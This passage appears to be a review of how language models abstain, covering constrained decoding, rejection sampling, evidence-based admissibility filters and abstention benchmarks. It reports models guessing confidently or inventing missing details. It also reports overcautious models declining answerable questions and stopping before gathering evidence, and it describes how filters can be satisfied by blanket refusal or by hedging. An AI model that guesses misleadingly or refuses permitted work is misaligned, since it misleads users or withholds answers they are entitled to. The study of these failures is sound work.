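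*Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines when the method helps. If the right answer has the required form, constrained decoding divides its probability by the product of the α values along the way, so the probability can rise but not fall. In the example, suppose that only outputs starting with B are right. The model produces them 10% of the time with or without the constraint. Without it, 89.1% of outputs are visibly invalid, so the software can try again or decline. With it, those outputs become valid but wrong ones that start with A, and the software can no longer detect the error from their form.

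### Correcting the distortion

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to choose A 8% of the time instead of 90%. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish with a valid output, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls "expected future grammaticality". That chance is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, which gives weights of 0.009 and 0.1. In practice there are too many continuations to calculate this chance exactly, so the software has to estimate it.

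Whenever the original method, ASAp, produces an invalid output, it subtracts that output's probability and tries again. Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.9 and has 100 equally likely continuations, only one of which is valid. Each new failure removes 0.009 from A's probability. A still has 82% of the remaining probability after 50 different failures, and falls to 8% only after all 99. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow when many errors are possible because it has to discover each one.

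Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do this work in advance. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and note which are valid. They then use these outputs to train SHIM, a small statistical model, to predict how likely an output is to end up valid, given the parser's current state and a candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

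The researchers tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas. They measured how far each method's output distribution was from the model's own distribution over valid outputs, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance averaged 0.16 for plain constrained decoding and 0.04 for the simpler full version of SHIM, which took about the same time. ASAp averaged 0.35 and took more than five times as long, but they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, before it could converge. Results on four database queries were mixed, with plain constrained decoding doing best on one.

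These figures measure how closely outputs match the model's preferences, not whether they are correct. If most of a model's valid outputs are false, a method that reproduces its preferences perfectly will also produce mostly false outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the grammar switched on, using rewards for complete outputs, so that it can learn which valid beginnings lead to good results.

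### Learning rules from a model's mistakes

A grammar can require that brackets in a program match, but it generally can't establish that values have the right type. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that its guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, not whether the finished program is semantically correct or terminates.

Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, use a model's own errors to find further rules. Their algorithm, PALLA, has four steps:

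1. The model writes a few dozen to a few hundred outputs without constraints.
2. A checker such as a compiler identifies the invalid ones, which the software groups by type of error.
3. A second language model writes short programs, called prefix filters, that recognise these errors in an unfinished output.
4. The software keeps a filter if it catches errors and almost never rejects a valid output from the model.

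During generation, a filter that detects an error stops the output. The software then blocks that beginning and starts again.

A prefix filter may reject valid outputs that the model rarely writes. One such filter rejects any TypeScript answer that begins with whitespace. This works for Qwen2.5-1.5B because its answers that began this way were almost always empty. But the filter would reject most answers from Gemma 3 12B, which often puts a blank line before a valid solution, so a filter learned for one model may not suit another.

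In one TypeScript test, filters raised the share of programs that compiled from 16% to 70%. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, but the filters also increased the number of tasks solved. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 with the filters and 16 without them. It needed about ten times as many tokens with the filters, because every rejected attempt uses computation. The filters did little for Gemma because its programs already compiled 95% of the time, which left too few errors to learn from.

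### Trying again until an output passes

The simplest way to filter complete outputs is to generate new ones until one passes. This method, called rejection sampling, preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs. In the example with A and B, 10.9% of unconstrained outputs are valid, so the software would need about nine tries on average.

If each try fails 50% of the time, independently of the others, eight tries all fail only 0.4% of the time. But a 50% failure rate can also mean that half the inputs always fail and the other half never do. In that case, more tries don't help, and the system has to abstain on half the inputs.

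Real failures lie between these extremes. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Xiao Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen model to translate English sentences into graphs of their meaning. Software checked that each graph was well formed, for example that every reference pointed to something in the graph. The table shows how often all eight tries failed for 1,132 test sentences, and the last column gives the rate expected if failures were independent.

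| Training sentences | One try invalid | All eight invalid | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| 1,256 | 33% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.4% | Below 0.00001% |

The unresolved share was 13 times the independent rate in the first row, 168 times in the second and over 100,000 times in the third. If π(x) is the chance that a try fails for input x, all k tries fail with probability π(x)^k. The average of this over all inputs is always at least as large as the average failure rate raised to the power k:

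mean of π(x)^k ≥ (mean of π(x))^k

With more than one try, the two sides are equal only if every input is equally hard. Zhang fitted a standard statistical model of how difficulty varies across inputs, and it predicted the eight-try results fairly well. If the model also holds beyond eight tries, which Zhang did not test, sixteen tries would still leave about 5% of the inputs in the first row unresolved. A developer therefore can't use a system's average failure rate alone to estimate how often it will have to abstain.

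Constrained decoding can produce a valid output even for these difficult inputs, provided the token limit is high enough. Ordinary token removal ensures that some valid ending exists, but that ending may not fit within the limit. With a limit of 68 tokens, it left 6.5% of the graphs unfinished. Zhang's version always keeps a complete valid ending available and uses it when necessary, so every graph was valid.

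With a generous length limit and 600 training sentences, Zhang's method produced only well-formed graphs, but they scored 76.5 out of 100 for their match with the reference graphs. Picking the most probable valid output from eight tries scored 69.6, since inputs with no valid output counted as zero. With all 9,057 training sentences, the scores were 92.0 for Zhang's method and 91.8 for repeated tries, so the two worked about equally well once the model rarely failed to produce a valid graph.

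When a filter is imperfect, each retry gives a wrong output another chance to pass. Suppose a model has not learned a person's birthday and generates false dates, 5% of which pass the filter. A system that allows one try releases a false date 5% of the time, while one that allows eight does so 34% of the time. Limiting the number of tries reduces this risk and saves computation.

### Judging a statement by its evidence

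*Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) proposes rules for the evidence behind a statement. It judges a statement by its modality (the kind of commitment it makes) and its grounding (the evidence available), regardless of whether the statement is true. The paper is an Internet-Draft from January 2026, a working document of a kind that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Internet-Drafts are not standards and lapse after six months, as this one did in July 2026.

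Software determines a statement's modality from phrases such as "should", "if" or "cannot determine". It also sorts the evidence into facts, which come from sources such as databases, and context, such as a user's goals. Each item is strong if it is confirmed and its confidence value is high enough, and weak otherwise. The combination of evidence determines what kinds of statement the system may make.

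| Evidence | Permitted statements |
|---|---|
| Strong facts, with strong context or none | Assertion, conditional, refusal |
| Strong facts with weak context | Conditional, refusal |
| Weak facts | Conditional, refusal |
| Context only, or nothing | Refusal |

Here "refusal" means an admission that the system can't determine the answer, so it is a form of abstention and not a safety refusal. Three replies about a birthday show how the rules work:

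- "She was born on 3 July" counts as an assertion. Without evidence it breaks the rules. With a database record that the software classes as a strong fact, it is acceptable, even if the record is wrong.
- "If the fan site is right, she was born on 3 July" is a conditional that states its condition. The rules accept it on that basis.
- "I cannot determine her date of birth" is always acceptable, whatever the evidence.

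According to the table, a system without evidence may only refuse. But the evaluation procedure accepts any conditional with a stated condition before it checks for evidence, so the second reply would pass even if no fan site existed.

The rules also do not compare the content of the evidence with the statement. A strong record of the woman's job title would permit an assertion about her birthday, unless whoever assembles the evidence leaves out irrelevant records. A stricter safeguard is that an agent's own output can never count as evidence for its claims, which stops a model from citing its earlier guesses.

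Phrase matching can also misclassify statements. A statement that matches no pattern counts as an assertion, and the sample phrases for refusals don't include "I don't know", so an implementer who used only those phrases would reject that answer for lack of evidence. Romanchuk's own example of a conditional is "If revenue impact is critical, Task X should be prioritized". The prescribed check for "should" comes before the one for an ordinary "if", so an implementer who followed that order strictly would classify the sentence as an assertion and reject it. The draft reports no implementation or test that might have exposed these problems.

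*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a filter that connects the evidence to the claim. Code keeps a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters and appears word for word in the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation style. A second model call must then judge that the quotations settle the whole claim and report that it has checked the context. If no finding passes, the system abstains. The code can reliably catch invented quotations, but the filter still depends on a language model to judge whether genuine quotations settle the claim.

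### Checking a whole argument

Many decisions depend on several connected claims. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a filter for such cases, with public benefits as one intended use. A language model drafts an argument as a network of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions, and fixed software accepts it only if it meets five conditions:

1. Every claim has a link to evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a person to approve.
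2. All evidence comes from authorised sources.
3. The argument includes every step that the procedure requires.
4. No claims contradict each other openly, unless the argument presents the conflict as a rebuttal.
5. A record shows which model, prompt and sources produced each part, and what people changed.

If an argument fails, the software lists the violations, and the model or a person revises the draft. For example, a draft might state that an applicant's income is below the legal limit but cite nothing. After the software sends it back, the next draft might cite a payslip. This would meet the first condition even if the payslip were from the wrong year, because the software checks only that a link exists, not that the evidence proves the claim. Telling the model which link is missing may encourage it to add one that satisfies the rule without supporting the claim.

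The label for assumptions is a better safeguard than the draft's conditionals because a person has to approve each assumption. Its effectiveness depends on how many assumptions people have to review and how carefully they read them. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and logical guarantees but gives no measurements of how often the system would accept a bad argument or block a good one.

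### Making unsupported questions impossible to express

A system can also decide what it can answer before it produces an answer. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes a system for sales staff who wanted figures from a database but couldn't write SQL, the standard database query language. If a model writes the query, a mistake can produce a believable wrong figure, and a user who can't read the query has no way to notice. Under Wu's rule, a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns.

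A request such as "phone sales" goes through four steps:

1. Software that includes a language model interprets the request and asks for missing details, such as the city.
2. Fixed code looks for a match among a few thousand question templates.
3. The system restates the question in plain words, and the user confirms it.
4. Fixed code turns the question into a query, and the database calculates the figure.

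If no template fits a question, the system suggests questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention and contrasts it with statistical abstention, in which a gate estimates whether an answer is right. Structural abstention needs no confidence score because the system cannot express the unsupported question as a query.

The templates can also expose requests that sound clear but have no single correct answer. Suppose a user asks for sales in "premium" and "standard" stores together, and some stores belong to both classes. Adding the two totals counts those stores twice. A model that writes queries might double-count them without warning, but Wu's system prompts the user to pick one class.

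The system ran for about two years at Apple, where Wu led the work. This shows the design is practical, but Wu publishes no figures on accuracy, speed or use, and the team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for details or declined. Wu's central claim, that visible refusals serve such users better than fluent errors, is also untested. Wu suggests testing it by giving both kinds of system the same questions and counting how many errors users notice.

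Apple's team eventually moved to an agent that looks up names and dates with software tools and writes its own queries. The agent could handle more questions, and the database still did the arithmetic, but Wu lists "fluent wrong answer" as its failure mode. The original design could also fail silently, because an error in a template produces the same wrong figure for everyone who uses it. Users might also confirm a question without reading it properly.

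### Can a filter do more than check what is checkable?

The main objection to admissibility filters is that an output can meet every condition and still be false. The table gives an example for each kind of filter and shows how far its designers have tested it.

| Filter | False output that could pass | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | A wrong date in the right format | Experiments on several models and tasks |
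| Learned prefix filters | A program that compiles but does the wrong thing | Five models, four tasks |
| Rules on modality and evidence | An assertion next to an unrelated record | None |
| Argument checking | A claim with irrelevant evidence | Worked examples only |
| Question templates | A figure from a faulty template | Two years in use, no figures |

A related objection is that a system can satisfy the conditions by saying very little. A program would comply fully with the Internet-Draft if it always answered "cannot determine" or if it added "if the available information is accurate" to every guess. Romanchuk acknowledges that excessive refusal may be undesirable but leaves the problem to other parts of the system.

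A defender can reply that a filter can only enforce conditions that software can check. Romanchuk argues that no authority on the truth exists for many statements, and that using one model to judge another is circular. The draft also describes admissibility as "necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness". This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a filter to guarantee truth. Software can come close to testing whether a program or calculation is correct, but for a stranger's birthday it can at best confirm that a named source gives the date.

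But the reply doesn't show that a particular condition is worth enforcing. As with a confidence gate, that depends on whether right answers pass more often than wrong ones. A filter can enforce its condition perfectly and still barely lower the risk, and only a test on answers with known outcomes would show this. Romanchuk, Moghaddam and Wu report no such test.

A filter can also make errors easier for people to find, whatever its effect on the average risk. A reader can look up an exact quotation from a named register in a minute. Hedged answers are also easier to check when they name a source, as in "If the 1975 parish register is right, she was born on 3 July", than when they say only "if the available information is accurate". A stricter rule could require every condition to name a source that the software can retrieve, which would also stop conditional answers from passing with no evidence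 behind them.

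## How well do current systems abstain?

In late 2026, the most cautious commercial models give few wrong answers in tests of factual recall. At least one leading model still guesses on most questions it can't answer, and another declines many questions that a rival answers correctly. A good test has to include both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a program that always declines would get full marks if every question were unanswerable.

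### Questions that call for an abstention

If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can say how much to give without knowing the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example to show why a model sometimes has to hold back. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sort into six overlapping kinds:

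- Nobody has established the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight.
- It is unclear what the user wants to know.

For maths and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models with up to 405 billion parameters, and measured how often each abstained when it should. The models almost always abstained on one set of unknowable questions and almost never did on a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

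Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, where such training raises accuracy. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and got worse on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

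The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that models can recognise that a problem has no solution yet fail to say so. Xie and colleagues' stopping rule makes use of this by checking the reasoning for 102 phrases of doubt.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite, correct answers cause the problem. They examined the open model Tülu 3 after each stage of its later training. The first two stages raised abstention on most kinds of question, but the last, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered it. This fits the earlier finding that a model learns to guess if abstentions and errors earn the same reward.

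A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with few unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty. But the models must already have been able to recognise some of the questions that called for abstention, or the prompt would not have helped so selectively.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe current products.

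### Flawed documents

Many systems answer from search results, which can be incomplete or contradictory. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) takes questions that leading models answered well and uses language models to damage the question or its documents, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or by leaving out the chief executive's name. After mild damage, the question can still be answered. After moderate or severe damage, the tested model is supposed to decline and pick the right reason from a list. The benchmark calls this "refusal", but it is abstention, not a safety refusal.

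With one document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, declining for the right reason on 73.0% of the questions it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the top model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. The models abstained more often than these scores suggest, because an abstention with the wrong reason received no credit. Models often cited missing information when the real problem was ambiguity or a mismatch in detail.

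Over-abstention was also severe. On the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that missed fewer abstentions generally declined more answerable questions. Up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by less than one percentage point.

Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also helped write and check the damaged items, so the tests may have favoured them. A human reviewer accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document test and 88.3% of one from the other, so some apparent failures probably come from faulty items.

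### How SimpleQA Verified scores a guess

Tests of factual recall use questions that have answers and check whether a model declines the ones it doesn't know. The best known is OpenAI's SimpleQA, which appeared earlier in the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions with doubtful reference answers, among others.

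The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two rates: right answers as a share of all questions, and right answers as a share of answers given. With c right answers, n questions and a answers given, it simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (n + a)

A wrong answer increases a without increasing c, so it scores worse than an abstention, but the penalty is mild. A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above half the current F1. That threshold is 27.8% for a model with an F1 of 55.6%, and 10% for a weaker model with an F1 of 20%.

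The table shows results from September 2025. The last column, calculated from the others, deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Answered | Right | Wrong | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 69.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 |
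| GPT-5 mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 23.1% | 24.6 | −5.8 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. F1 alone doesn't show this difference, which matters most for reliability.

None of these models had access to tools such as web search. Haas and colleagues report that scores were nearly perfect with such tools. The table therefore measures what models can answer from training alone and when they abstain, not how often a chatbot with search would mislead its users.

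### The best scores in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors more heavily. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly right answer earns 0. The average is multiplied by 100 to give a score between −100 and 100. A guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

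The first results were poor. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always declined to answer would have come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Even so, the top three models on 1 November 2026 were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

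The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that weren't fully right, including abstentions:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

It therefore differs from risk, which leaves out abstentions. The table lists the published leaders in score, accuracy and hallucination rate. The remaining figures are approximations calculated from the formulas.

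| Model and setting | Score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 46 or less | 48% or less | 2–4% | about half or more | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the rest. Its risk was between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable is the more useful of the two only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

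Scores have risen partly because models answer more questions correctly and partly because they abstain more often instead of answering wrongly. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36% of questions correctly in the original test, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Fable 5.1 is far more accurate but seems to abstain less readily when it lacks the answer. The two models were tested on different versions, so this comparison is rough.

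A model can have a low hallucination rate without having good judgement. MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis list, with a rate of 1%. A model that small could probably answer few of the questions correctly, and it could reach such a rate by declining almost all of them.

### Caution that withholds good answers

Two recent tests suggest that over-abstention has become a serious problem in some of the newest models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. One condition included the correct option, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the correct option was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time and the Claude models between 36% and 48.5%.

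Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, much less than it should have. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, GPT-6 Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Even Astra chose an option about 26% of the time when every option was wrong. The differences between models seem to come more from their general willingness to answer than from their ability to notice that the correct option is missing.

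Not all of the 63% is over-abstention, because a model that doesn't know the answer should decline even when the right option is listed. Removing that option wouldn't change its response, which could also partly explain why the increase is small.

*EarthRecord* (November 2026) gives clearer evidence because it shows which declined questions another model could answer. It tested agents (models that use software tools over several steps) on questions about satellite images. Some questions required the agent to recognise something in an image, some required a calculation, and some came with too little evidence to answer. The table shows how often models replied that the evidence was insufficient.

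| Model | Recognition questions | Calculation questions | Unanswerable questions (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 0% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 0% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 0.4% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 0.7% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.2% | 41.4% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 declined almost every unanswerable question and few answerable ones, so a model can abstain well on this test without losing many answers. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra could have obtained the evidence, but it usually stopped after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image.

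A more elaborate system can also become too cautious. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 53% of the unanswerable questions correctly in one part of a document test. A multi-agent version raised this to 91%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66% to 46%.

### When an agent should stop or ask

An agent that sends an email or deletes a file without sufficient grounds can do damage that a later correction won't undo. It can abstain by stopping, asking the user or looking for more evidence, and the right choice can change halfway through a task.

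*AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task an agent should carry out with a version in which it should hold back. One of its measures counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the first version, so an agent gets no credit for holding back on a task it couldn't do anyway. In results from July 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, held back correctly in 77.6% of these pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5, 65.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, which suggests that newer models don't automatically hold back more reliably. Comparisons between companies are less certain, because the GPT and Gemini models ran in different software.

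Prompts can greatly increase how often robot-control models abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested two such models on commands that were, for example, contradictory or physically impossible. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained about 12% of the time and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 about 19%. With a defensive prompt, the rates rose to 82% and 92%. These rates don't measure how often the same prompt makes a robot decline a command it could safely carry out, which a developer would also need to know.

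### What the scores can hide

Benchmarks define abstention differently. SimpleQA Verified counts "I'm not sure, but I think it's 3 July" as an answer because it commits to a date. AbstentionBench's definition of abstention includes expressions of uncertainty and caveats, so its grader could count the same reply as an abstention. A model that hedges every guess could therefore have a lower measured abstention rate on SimpleQA Verified than on AbstentionBench.

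The graders are usually language models, and they make mistakes. The one in AbstentionBench matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same replies ten times and looked for disagreements. In one difficult case, the question was how long a television character had worked in a department. The reference answer was seven years, but the reply was that the series never states it. A grader could treat this reply as a false claim or as an admission of ignorance.

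Faulty reference answers favour models that abstain, because a model that gives the true answer loses a point while one that abstains loses nothing. In the final stages of cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 54.0 to 56.5, and it rose to 58.4 when the graders also accepted small deviations in numbers. Earlier stages had favoured questions that several models got wrong, which probably increased the share of faulty questions.

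Benchmarks also differ in how much credit they give for declining. *VB* (2026), which tests what is visible in images, gives partial credit for an abstention, whereas AA-Omniscience gives none. On VB's 300 main questions, GPT-5 declined 78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14, so changing the credit could shift their relative scores. Comparing models at the same answer rate (matched coverage) would avoid this problem, but ordinary leaderboards don't do this.

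Even accuracy on answerable questions can hide lost answers, because newly corrected answers offset them. Zhang found that one method of teaching an image model to abstain lowered this accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model had lost 62 right answers and corrected 41 wrong ones.

There is much less evidence about long answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether better behaviour on short questions carries over to replies with dozens of claims.

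The scores also don't show what makes a commercial system decline. Its "I don't know" could come from training, a hidden instruction or a separate gate, and an outside tester sees only the reply. This matters when a supplier releases a new version. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Sol declined 4.6% of the recognition questions and GPT-6.1 Sol declined 29.7%, so a business that switched from one to the other would have to measure its answer rate again.
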